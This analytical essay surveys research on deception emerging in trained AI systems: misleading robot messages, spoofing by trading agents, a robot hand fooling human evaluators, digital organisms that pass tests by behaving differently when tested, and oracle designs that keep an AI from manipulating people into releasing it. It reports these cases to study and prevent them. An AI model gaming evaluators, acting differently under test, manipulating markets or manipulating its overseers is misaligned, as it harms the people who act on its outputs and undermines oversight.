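In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) give a much clearer example of misleading signals. They trained teams of simulated robots on a grid. In two tasks, six robots had to cover an area as quickly as possible, and each robot earned a reward for every cell it reached before any other robot. In a third task, 16 robots had to reach their own destinations without getting in each other's way. Robots within range exchanged lists of numbers that their networks computed from their observations. Training rewarded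 every robot for the whole team's success, and the robots learned to share useful information.

Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one robot with a selfish one that learned to maximize only its own reward, while the rest of the team stopped learning. They compared a version that could send messages with one that couldn't. Finally, they let the team resume training with the selfish robot present.

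| Average return of the selfish robot | With messages | Without messages | With messages, after the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering an area | 103.7 | 45.5 | 32.9 |
| Covering half of a divided area | 90.9 | 27.6 | 10.4 |
| Reaching a destination | 37.7 | 17.8 | 5.6 |

In the first task, the average return of the other robots fell from 67.1 to 45.6 when the selfish robot could send messages and to 58.6 when it couldn't, so its messages caused more of the loss than the rest of its selfish behavior did.

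To find out what the messages conveyed, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct a robot's observations from the cooperative team's messages. It reconstructed the team's observations well, but the selfish robot's messages decoded into false maps of which cells that robot had covered. The other robots' estimates of the covered area also became wrong. This meets both parts of the definition of functional deception. The messages made the receivers less accurate, and training favored them, without any reward for deception itself, because the errors left more cells for the sender.

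The deception depended on the conflict. When the selfish robot had a separate area to itself, being able to send messages made no difference to performance. A sender that maximizes only its own reward gains nothing by misleading others if they can't reduce that reward.

However, the experiment was unusually favorable to deception. The other robots couldn't adapt while the selfish robot was learning. The training method also traced how changes in the selfish robot's messages affected the other robots' actions, and reinforced messages that led them to act in its favor. A sender that had to discover such messages through its own rewards alone would probably learn more slowly. Once the other robots retrained, they recovered almost all of their losses, and the selfish robot did worse than it had without messages. But the two sides learned only in turn, so the experiment doesn't show which would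 do better if both kept adapting.

Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, tested a defense that requires no retraining. A robot that receives a report works out what it would do in the situation described and compares this with what the sender does next. It trusts the sender more if the two match and less if they don't. A selfish robot that reports a false map but moves according to the real one reveals the truth through its movements, much as the foraging robots did when they gathered at the food.

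In the area-covering task, this check protected the team about as well as a message filter that needed its own training. But it assumes that the team shares the same decision rule, that messages describe observations in a form the receivers can evaluate, and that a trusted third party can confirm each robot's location. A narrower signal, such as a single light, would provide much less to compare with the sender's actions.

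### Misleading by movement

Agents can also mislead without a dedicated signal. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022), players can only move and shoot. Four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, a red soldier tries to find and kill the general, and a green soldier cuts down trees. The red soldier can see the others' teams, but the blue and green soldiers have to guess from what the others do. More recent experiments on hidden identities and bargaining often use language models that talk, such as the *Among Us* players in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and the bidders in *Evolving Deception* (2026).

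Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of players on the ordinary rewards of the game and four others in which the red soldier also earned a bonus for misleading observers. The bonus is −log ρ, where

ρ = (probability of the action for a red soldier) / (average probability of the action over all roles).

The average weights each role by how likely an observer thinks it is. If red soldiers take an action 10 percent of the time and the weighted average is 40 percent, ρ is 1/4. An observer who sees the action should then think the soldier is only a quarter as likely to be red as they thought before. The bonus directly rewards the red soldier for making observers less accurate about its role.

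With the bonus, the average probability that blue players assigned to the true roles fell from 0.707 to 0.617. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a player who knew only its own role and the size of each team would score 0.659. The blue players therefore seem to have done worse than if they had observed nothing, although the margins of error (0.07 and 0.08) are wide enough that both results are compatible with 0.659. The benefit to the red soldier was also small. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where losing is −10 and winning is 10.

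Without the bonus, the red soldier never learned to mislead, even though it was in direct conflict with the blue team. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may have been less useful than they expected or too hard to discover. The second explanation seems plausible, because a soldier would have to mislead convincingly over many moves before it benefited, whereas a single false light can work at once. *AI Deception* distinguishes deception that training explicitly rewards from deception that emerges without such a reward. The red soldier's deception was explicitly rewarded, so it shows that a learner can mislead by movement alone, but not that conflict will lead it to do so.

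The green soldier is a better candidate for emergent deception. It had no bonus and no stake in the fight over the general, and its actions revealed its role at first but became increasingly misleading over time. Aitchison and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the red soldier had learned to act like a green one. This would have made blue players hostile to anyone who seemed green, so the green soldier would have had to hide its role to survive. If they are right, one sender's deception can make honesty dangerous for another sender that has no conflict of interest with anyone.

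### Imitation and arbitrary signals

Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025), in *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, studied how conflict affects the form of a signal. Their agents first learned to recognize images of handwritten digits and earned a reward for the correct response to each. The agents could then also send each other drawings made of two curved lines. Receivers processed drawings and real digits with the same neural network and had no other way to tell them apart.

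In one version, senders were rewarded when a drawing tricked a receiver into responding as if it were a real digit, and receivers were penalized for being fooled. As the receivers became harder to fool, the drawings came to closely resemble real digits. In another version, both sides gained when the receiver chose the action the sender intended. Those drawings soon stopped resembling digits and became abstract symbols. When agents trained on deception for 300 rounds and then began to cooperate, their realistic drawings also gradually turned into symbols.

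Like the soldier with the bonus, these senders deceived because Spiegel and colleagues rewarded them for it. More interestingly, the resemblance persisted under deception but was lost under cooperation. A deceiver has to match whatever its victims already respond to, as *Photuris* fireflies and drongos do, while partners with common interests can use any signal that they both keep to.

Spiegel and colleagues point out that a sender can make such replicas only if its channel can reproduce the original. Two curved lines can reproduce a digit but not a detailed photograph. A narrow channel therefore prevents some deception. The foraging robots didn't face this limit, because the lights they had learned to follow were no more complicated than the ones they could produce.

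## Whether trained AI systems meet the conditions for deceptive signaling

Researchers built most of those robots and programs to study signaling, and they often made conflict part of the design. Companies train AI systems for other purposes, such as reading X-rays, trading shares or moving a robot's arm. An argument that such systems could also come to mislead people needs five steps:

1. Someone acts on the system's output.
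2. The reward in training depends on how that person or program reacts.
3. An output can earn a high reward without being good for the receiver.
4. The system can change its output without any change in the facts.
5. Training can therefore favor misleading outputs, whether they are sentences, movements or numbers.

None of the four conditions requires language, beliefs or plans. The robots that used blue lights while competing for food met all four, and a *Photuris* firefly meets them too, with natural selection in place of training.

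The conclusion is only that training can favor misleading outputs. *AI Deception* describes deception as inevitable in systems with enough capability and incentive, once outside conditions trigger it. That claim seems too strong, because the red soldier in Aitchison and colleagues' game learned to mislead only with a special bonus.

### Reactions to a narrow output

Financial markets are a good place to look for reactions to narrow signals, because exchanges record every order. A limit order offers to buy or sell some shares at a stated price. It waits in a public list called the order book until another trader accepts it or the sender withdraws it. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measure the balance between the two sides of the book as

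ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a),

where V_b is the number of shares that traders are offering to buy at the best current price and V_a is the number they are offering to sell. The book is buy-heavy if ω is above 1/3 and sell-heavy if it is below −1/3. With 300 shares on each side, ω is 0. A single extra order to buy 900 shares raises it to 0.6.

Other traders respond strongly to this number. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, orders for the immediate purchase of Apple shares arrived at a rate of 0.525 per second when the order book was buy-heavy and 0.060 per second when it was sell-heavy. In a practice called spoofing, a trader who wants to sell can therefore post a large buy order, sell to the traders who react to it, and then cancel the buy order.

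Cartea and colleagues worked out when a learning algorithm's most profitable strategy would include spoofing, even though none of its available actions is spoofing by itself. The conditions held for every stock they considered, provided that the algorithm's owner was willing enough to risk holding unwanted shares, since another trader may accept the false order before the algorithm withdraws it. Spoofing became less attractive as the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. These results show that real traders react in a way that an algorithm could exploit, but not that any algorithm on Nasdaq has done so.

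A trading agent can also manipulate a price when there is nobody to mislead, so some recent experiments are weaker evidence of deception than they first appear. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent in a market where a formula set the price and there were no other traders to mislead. Purchases raised the price and sales lowered it, but an order ten times as large had only a 26 percent greater lasting effect. The agent had to start and finish with no shares, so it could profit only from the effect of its own trades on the price. It learned to profit this way from simulated trades, without knowing the formula, as long as random price movements were not too large.

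The market in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) did include other traders, 20,000 small investors who tended to buy after prices had risen. Artificial evolution shaped a network with just two outputs, how much to buy and how much to sell. The network bought shares for about 26 days, pushed the price up for 38 days by buying and selling at the same time, and then sold over about 130 days before starting again. It earned an average return of 37.7 percent over 2,000 trading days.

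When Zhou and colleagues removed the investors, who seem to be victims of a false signal, from a simplified mathematical version of the market, the price swing fell only from 2.27 to 2.17 percent. The cycles came mainly from the rule linking orders to prices, under which an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. To show that manipulation works by misleading someone, researchers need to remove the receivers, or their response to the signal, and check whether the manipulation still benefits the manipulator.

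### Rewards that depend on the reaction

A well-known early case, involving a simulated robot hand, comes from research on training programs to pursue goals that are hard to express as a formula. In the method described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people without special expertise compared two clips of a program's behavior and chose the better one. A second program learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The clips lasted one or two seconds, according to DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*. Each choice conveys one bit, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that about 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

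The method went wrong when the task was to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which can easily look like a grasp to viewers who can't judge depth. If the evaluators preferred these clips because they thought the robot had grasped the object, the pose was functional deception. OpenAI reports this as a single example, without figures, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

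The hand might have failed just as badly with no human judges, since robots learn many useless movements. A better test would change only whether the learner's output can affect anyone. Mizuta (2020) ran such a test in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*. The simulated market had 900 ordinary traders, who expected the price to return to a fixed underlying value but also expected recent trends to continue. One additional trader followed a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Mizuta started with random lists and bred the most profitable ones for 1,500 generations, which took 15 million runs of the market.

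With the best list, the trader bought many shares early on and drove up the price. Other traders took this as a sign of further rises and kept buying after the trader had largely stopped. The trader then sold at the higher price. Mizuta also ran the search with a fixed series of prices that the trader's orders couldn't change, much as developers test a strategy on historical data. With the best list from that search, the trader mainly bought shares while they were below their underlying value and didn't manipulate the market.

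The possible actions and the measure of success were the same in both searches, so the manipulation depended on the market's reaction. The price also kept rising after the trader's main purchases, which suggests that other traders' expectations drove much of the rise. But Mizuta ran the whole search only once, and the market repeated the same random events in every trial, so the winning list might be useless in any other market. The result shows that selection can find such a strategy, but it doesn't show that selection will do so easily.

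### Why fixed labels give no incentive to mislead

A classifier that learns from fixed labels is in much the same position as Mizuta's trader with fixed prices. Suppose a program scores X-rays for fractures, and 30 percent of X-rays with a certain appearance show one. Experts labeled all the training images in advance. A common training rule uses the logarithmic measure of inaccuracy as the penalty. If it gives these X-rays a score of *q*, its average penalty is

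−0.3 log₂ *q* − 0.7 log₂ (1 − *q*).

The penalty is lowest when *q* is 0.3, the true frequency. A score of 0.6 would raise it from 0.88 to 1.15 bits. The formula doesn't depend on what a doctor does after seeing the score.

The program can still be badly wrong if it was trained on too few examples, fails on images from a different machine, or repeats the experts' mistakes. A doctor who trusts it will then have less accurate probabilities. But an error's effect on doctors can't cause training to reinforce it, so the error isn't functional deception. *AI Deception* similarly distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model produces content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its sources but gains nothing from anyone's reaction.

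Now suppose doctors order a second scan whenever the score is at least 0.5. The company notices that they ignore many lower scores and retrains the program to produce scores that doctors act on. A score of 0.3 now gets no reward and a score of 0.6 gets the full reward, so training raises the score for the same X-rays. If doctors take the new scores at face value, the average Brier score of their probabilities for these X-rays worsens from 0.42 to 0.60. All four conditions now hold, even though nobody at the company wanted to mislead anyone and the output is still a single number.

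In practice, the two kinds of training can be hard to separate. If a company trains ten classifiers on fixed labels and keeps the one that doctors like best, the doctors' reactions have influenced the result, though only through a choice among ten candidates. Labels that the company collects after doctors see the scores may also depend on those reactions, because some forecasts change the outcomes they predict.

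### When the reward and the receiver's interest diverge

The conflict of interest in the X-ray example came from a poorly chosen measure of success, but in a market it exists from the start, because one trader's profit is often another's loss. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) rewarded a learning agent only for its trading profit, minus a small fee for each request it sent to the exchange. The simulated market had 1,000 traders who ignored the order book and ten fast traders who used it to predict prices.

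The agent could buy immediately, offer to buy slightly below the current price, renew or cancel its offers, sell its shares, or do nothing. Each action is harmless by itself. In Byrd's example, the same eight orders and cancellations amount to spoofing in one sequence but not in another.

Byrd measured spoofing with a detector trained on the orders of a hand-written spoofing program. The detector gives a score near 1 to sequences that closely resemble spoofing. Byrd compared the full agent with one that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing, and with two that used the detector during training. One of these two became less likely to choose actions that would complete a suspicious sequence, and the other received a smaller reward for profits from such sequences.

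| Version of the agent | Agent's daily profit | Average daily result of the order-book traders, except the fastest | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could only buy at once, sell or do nothing | $405 | −$1,776 | 0.000 |
| All actions | $61,764 | −$756,587 | 0.755 |
| All actions, suspicious ones less likely | $21,871 | −$83,964 | 0.043 |
| All actions, lower reward for suspicious profits | $19,987 | −$86,130 | 0.072 |

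The full agent learned to spoof without being told to. The traders who ignored the order book did better when the agent spoofed, so the harm fell on those who reacted to the false orders. This makes Byrd's experiment better evidence of deceptive signaling than the markets in which a formula sets the price. However, Byrd had checked beforehand that a fixed spoofing strategy was possible with the actions available to the agent and would be profitable.

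Byrd's averages imply that the ten traders who used the order book together lost about $7 million a day. The agent earned less than 1 percent of this, and nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 traders who ignored the order book. Training reinforced spoofing because it earned the agent this small profit, and the receivers' much larger losses had no effect on the agent's reward.

Market manipulation can harm people who don't trade in that market. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) trained an agent to trade in a market whose prices determined a benchmark, a published number on which other contracts can depend. The manipulating agent earned less from its trades but significantly more from the benchmark. Shearer and Rauterberg conclude that, under natural assumptions, third parties with the opposite stake in the benchmark lose as a result.

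The best reply to all these cases is that designers choose the reward, so they can remove the conflict. DeepMind points out that someone who compares clips during training can notice unwanted behavior and correct it. Byrd's detector also greatly reduced the measured spoofing. But the two agents that trained with it still earned about 50 times as much as the restricted agent, and the order-book traders still lost nearly 50 times as much. The agents may have found legitimate ways to profit or misled other traders in ways the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behavior the detector recognizes.

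Choosing the right reward is also difficult. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' accounts of unexpected results from artificial evolution. In one, an evolving program that was supposed to repair faulty sorting software made it always return an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list is never out of order. Similarly, the designers of the robot hand wanted to reward grasping but instead rewarded whatever looked like grasping to the evaluators.

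### Outputs that can depart from the facts

A system can mislead only if its output can change while the facts stay the same. Measuring what a program does will not always prevent this. Performance generally depends on ability, much as a stag's roar depends on his size, but a case in Lehman and colleagues' collection shows how the connection can fail.

Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. He wanted to remove mutations that made them copy faster, so whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while but then started to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when given those inputs, so they passed the test but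 copied quickly in their normal environment.

This case meets all four conditions. The test program acted on a single number, and an organism's survival depended on the result. Organisms that appeared slow could leave more copies, although Ofria wanted to remove them. They could appear slow because the test inputs differed from those in their normal environment.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but the organisms then evolved to only sometimes carry out the tasks that sped up their copying. If an organism speeds up with probability *p*, independently in the test and afterward, its chance of being slow in the test and fast afterward is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at one in four when *p* is 1/2. An organism could therefore benefit even though it could no longer recognize the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying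 rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Language models as of late 2026 also often recognize tests, so their behavior in a test may differ from their behavior in ordinary use.

OpenAI fixed the problem with the robot hand by adding thick white lines to the image. The lines helped the evaluators judge depth, so a hand in front of the object looked less like a hand around it.

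Byrd's restricted agent couldn't spoof because it had no offers to withdraw, so each of its orders was a genuine trade. Its small number of actions doesn't by itself explain its honesty, because Mizuta's trader had a similar set of three actions and still manipulated the market. Its genuine purchases raised the price and led the other traders to expect further rises. Byrd's market had no traders who followed trends, and the agent there could hold only a set quantity of shares. Whether a sender can mislead therefore depends on what receivers infer from its output as well as on what it can do.

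### How training differs from natural selection

Mimicry spreads in fireflies because females that imitate well leave more descendants than those that don't. Most AI training involves no such population. The usual method, called gradient training, calculates how a small change in each of a neural network's connections would affect the reward, then adjusts all the connections slightly to raise it. A misleading output can therefore become more common within a single network if it earns more reward than the network's other outputs.

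Gradient training can produce deception more directly than random mutation can. Smith and colleagues mention a kind of image generator that is rewarded during training for pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. Gradient training can trace the second network's calculations to find which changes to a picture would fool it. Smith and colleagues compare the generator to a stick insect, because it always produces fakes and never decides to trick anyone.

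Gradient training can also fail to find a misleading strategy that would be rewarded. When random price movements were large, Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent couldn't find the profitable manipulation, though neither could the other methods they tried. The success of a deceptive strategy in animals or simple robots therefore doesn't show that a particular training method will find it.

Deceptive animals often depend on being rare, whereas a company can deploy thousands of copies of one network that all mislead in the same way. Receivers who trust the system because of its record before retraining may be slow to notice that it now misleads them.

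The other traders in the simulated markets follow fixed rules, so the simulations can't show how receivers would adapt. A real trader who lost more than $750,000 a day would soon stop using the order book or leave the market. Byrd's and Mizuta's experiments therefore resemble the period just after mimicry begins, before the victims have responded.

Real traders still respond to order books even though spoofing is well known. Byrd reports that in 2020 a US regulator filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases, including one with a record settlement of $920 million. Cartea and colleagues' data from 2023 show a strong response to the balance of orders. Traders probably lose less to spoofing than they would by ignoring the order book, just as babblers lose less to drongos' false alarms than they would by ignoring all the drongos' alarms.

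Because receivers adapt slowly, AI is less like the long arms races in nature, but deception is no less likely. A doctor may never learn whether a particular score was right, so training could exploit the same mistake for a long time. A more reassuring difference is that designers can change the reward or stop the training, which has no counterpart in nature, but they have to notice the problem first. Ofria noticed because he could measure the organisms' copying rates outside the test.

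### Which claims need intention

None of these cases shows that a program wanted to fool anyone. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn AI researchers against repeating mistakes from earlier work on whether apes could learn language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words creatively. The psychologist Herb Terrace later analyzed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs. Nim may have just kept signing until he got what he wanted.

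Summerfield and colleagues see similar risks in research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that humans don't share. They ask researchers to rely less on anecdotes, include control conditions, state their theories clearly, and avoid describing AI systems as having thoughts and desires without good evidence. They take the danger seriously and argue that this is a reason to seek better evidence.

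This criticism also applies to some of the evidence here. Lehman and colleagues describe the digital organisms as "playing dead", and they chose the best stories from 90 submissions. A collection like this can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Mizuta's comparison is more informative because it has a control condition, as is Byrd's, which has several.

Mizuta's best strategy also shows that a sender can mislead others without perception or planning, which *AI Deception* lists among the capabilities that deception requires. The strategy was a fixed list of actions with no inputs, so it couldn't observe the other traders or form beliefs about them, but it still exploited their expectations. Perception and planning may be necessary for strategic deception.

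Researchers need different evidence for different claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does the claim require intention? |
|---|---|---|
| An output misled someone | The facts, the output and its effect on the receiver's probabilities | No |
| Training favored the output because it misled | The output becomes less common when its effect on receivers no longer affects the reward | No |
| The system chose the output to create a false belief | Its choices change appropriately with what the receiver knows | Yes |
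| The system hides its goals from its developers | Evidence of its beliefs and goals across many situations | Yes |

Smith and colleagues explain why claims about intention are hard to test. They want to evaluate detectors for strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. This requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. But whether a case is strategic depends on what the system believes and wants, and these questions may not have definite answers for current language models. A model that deceives in a fictional scenario, for example, may only be playing the role it was given.

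Narrow systems avoid part of this problem because researchers can record the state, the output and the receiver's response in a simulation, and so test for functional deception without deciding what the system believes. Smith and colleagues agree that researchers can measure and reduce many forms of deceptive behavior without settling whether the model intends them. They focus on strategic deception because a system that understood the tests might work to defeat them.

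Intention also matters for predicting what a system will do next. If the robot hand learned a pose that looked good from one camera, a second camera should expose the failure, and the hand would need more training to find another pose that looked successful. A robot that understood what the evaluators could see might choose a new pose immediately. Changing the camera might therefore help distinguish these explanations, which can't be done from the original clips alone.

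The law can depend on intention too. Byrd notes that US law defines spoofing as making an offer with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts, and that the regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading. An agent that learned to spoof without its owner's knowledge might therefore violate no rule, even though it harms other traders as a deliberate spoofer would. Mizuta suggests making developers responsible for preventing manipulation by their programs, so a court would not have to decide what a program intended.

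## Restricting an AI system's output to make it safe

In the X-ray and market examples, training favored misleading outputs because the reward depended on how people or other programs reacted. A designer can try to prevent this by limiting which outputs the system can give, or by stopping those reactions from affecting its reward. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes one design for each approach.

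Both designs are oracles, AI systems that can act on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it always chooses the answer with the highest expected reward, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it, which would bring it the maximum reward. An unrestricted oracle would therefore give that answer to every question. They reason that a design that is safe under these worst-case assumptions should also be safe for weaker systems.

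### A short list of answers

A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a short list of answers that its designers judge to be safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". Designers who want more variety could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The oracle would still receive the most reward by getting itself released, but no answer on the list would achieve that.

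For example, the list might contain the names of companies, and the oracle might have to pick the one whose shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week, the oracle earns

R = (*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of companies and *r* is the rank of the chosen company. With five companies, choosing the best one earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0.

The oracle's reward has to depend only on its current answer. If it could also gain from later questions, it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release.

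People see the answer before the week is over, so the oracle can also earn a reward by changing the result. Suppose it earns 1 for naming the best performer and 0 otherwise. Company A has a 40 percent chance of doing best if the oracle names nobody, and 45 percent if the oracle names A. Company B is small, and investors would raise its chance from 10 to 70 percent if they heard the oracle name it. The oracle therefore has the highest expected reward if it names B. The answer will probably come true, but it misleads anyone who takes it as information about B's business.

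Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The share question would qualify if naming any company raised its chance by five percentage points, because A would still be the best choice. A question about tomorrow's weather qualifies because the weather doesn't depend on the answer.

Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers doesn't make it honest, since one bit is enough for a bluff in poker or a biased investigation. The list is meant to limit the damage a dishonest answer can do, so designers have to judge in advance how people will act on each answer. A commenter on *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 competition for good questions to ask an oracle, imagines a list of several courses of action, one of which would stop a hostile AI that someone else is about to build. If the hostile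 AI would give the oracle a high reward, the oracle would recommend a different action. Following that recommendation could be disastrous, even though every answer on the list is safe to read.

The restriction also rules out many useful questions, although designers can get answers to some of them indirectly. To find out which research project deserves funding, they could fund the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle if its choice does better. *Contest* suggests doing this with a list of a million projects. The oracle's answer would then carry about 20 bits, so the list is short only compared with everything a person could write.

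### Two safe answers that are unsafe together

Suppose the designers are confident that any five-bit message is safe, which gives them a list of 32 safe answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half would come from the safe list, but the designers haven't checked the 1,024 combinations the halves can form, and one of these might be a message that gets both oracles released.

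The danger depends on when the oracles receive their rewards. If people can check the first half of the answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before running the second oracle, the first gains nothing from completing a dangerous message. If they can't judge the first half until they see the second, both oracles can gain by each supplying part of that message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend splitting a question only into parts whose answers people can verify one at a time.

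### An answer that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads them. Most of the time, the designers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, they hide the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event, E, and write the reward as

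R′ = I_E × R,

where R is the reward for accuracy and I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose erasures happen 1 percent of the time. After an erasure, an accurate answer would earn a reward of 0.8, and a manipulative one would earn 0.3. The expected reward is therefore 0.008 for the accurate answer and 0.003 for the manipulative one. The manipulative answer might persuade every reader to release the oracle, but this would not increase the oracle's reward, because people read only answers that have already earned zero.

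The low-bandwidth oracle has an incentive to manipulate people, but restricting it to a list of answers leaves it few ways to do so. Its safety depends on the designers' judgment of every answer on that list. The counterfactual oracle has many ways to manipulate people but no incentive to, provided that its answers are scored by an automatic system it can't influence.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw a forecast, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company earned 70 percent of its original profit plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts. During training, its average squared error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

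If nobody saw the forecast, one company would earn 6. The trained network forecasts 6, but publishing this raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Across all 26 companies, the average squared error on published forecasts would level off at about 19, a typical error of 4.4. A network rewarded for accurate published forecasts would instead learn to forecast 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. This forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning that it is accurate once people have reacted to it, but it raises the company's profit by three-quarters. The counterfactual oracle is somewhat less accurate about the real world, but its training doesn't reward it for changing the world.

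Erasures are also inconvenient. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, the designers must be ready to test the treatment after an erasure, or the automatic system will have no result to compare with the oracle's answer. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because if the first oracle expected this, it would forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

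An oracle with no incentive to mislead people can still pass on a misleading message from another source. One entry in *Contest* proposed asking the oracle to predict a message that its users would write to their past selves a week later if an erasure occurred. The entrant then pointed out that a hostile AI might arise during that week and write the message instead. An oracle motivated only by accuracy would reproduce the hostile AI's message. A longer message could do more harm, so the width of the channel matters even for such an oracle.

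### Scoring a single probability

Many systems output just one probability, such as the chance of rain or of a bank failure. The usual way to reward honest forecasts is with a scoring rule, which awards points once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if forecasters can expect the most points by reporting the probability they believe, as with the logarithmic penalty for the X-ray program. The quadratic score, which is also proper, is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. If an event has a true probability of *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected quadratic score is

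*q*² + (1 − *q*)² − 2(*p* − *q*)².

The first two terms measure how predictable the event is. Together they equal 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for an event that is certain to happen or certain not to. The last term is the penalty for inaccuracy. A weather forecaster can't change the chance of rain, so they can raise the expected score only by reducing the penalty. But if people react to the forecast in ways that affect the outcome, the forecaster can also raise the score by making the outcome more predictable.

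Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate this with a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers are more likely to withdraw their money if the forecast is high. If the AI forecasts a probability of *p*, the true probability of a run becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

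The forecast matches the true probability at 10, 60 and 90 percent, so all three are self-fulfilling.

| Forecast | True chance of a run | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecasts of 10 and 90 percent are both accurate and earn the same score, although the first will probably leave the bank standing and the second will probably ruin it. The 60 percent forecast is just as accurate but scores much lower because it leaves the outcome uncertain. A forecast of 100 percent scores highest, even though it is slightly inaccurate. Most of the harm in this example comes from causing the run, since readers who believe the forecast overestimate the risk by only 5.4 percentage points.

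The forecast with the highest expected score is usually not self-fulfilling, because a slight exaggeration can make the event more predictable with only a tiny penalty for inaccuracy. Raising the forecast from 90 to 91 percent, for example, raises the true chance of a run to about 90.6 percent. The added predictability raises the expected score by 0.010, while the inaccuracy lowers it by only 0.00003. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the relation between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relations, then with probability 1 no self-fulfilling forecast strictly between 0 and 100 percent has the highest expected score.

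### How far the best forecast can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper limit on how inaccurate the best forecast can be. Let *L* be the most that the true probability can change for each point of change in the forecast. For the quadratic score and two outcomes, the forecast's error is at most *L* times its distance from 50 percent. If *L* is 0.2, for example, the error can't exceed 10 percentage points.

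A forecaster with fairly little influence over an outcome can get its best expected score by claiming certainty, even when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose an honest forecast would be 87.5 percent, and any other forecast moves the true probability a fifth of the way from 87.5 percent toward that forecast. A forecast of 100 percent raises the true probability to 90 percent and has an expected score of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the honest forecast.

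In simulations with two outcomes, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit whenever *L* was 0.5 or less. Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 948 random cases with five outcomes and measured the error as the square root of the summed squared differences between forecast and true probabilities. The error averaged 0.100 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. These are artificial cases with a linear relation between forecast and outcome, so they don't show how large the errors would be in a real market or election.

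### Two outcomes or three

Another scoring rule can reduce the error. With two outcomes, if forecasts have only a bounded influence on the true probability, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some proper rule brings the best forecast as close to honest as the designer likes. Their proof uses rules whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast. In one such rule, the expected score is

e^(*kp*) × (1/*k* + *q* − *p*),

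where a larger *k* makes the stakes rise more steeply. The rule is proper, and when forecasts affect the outcome, the error of the best forecast is at most *L*/*k*. With *L* = 0.5 and *k* = 50, for example, it is at most one percentage point.

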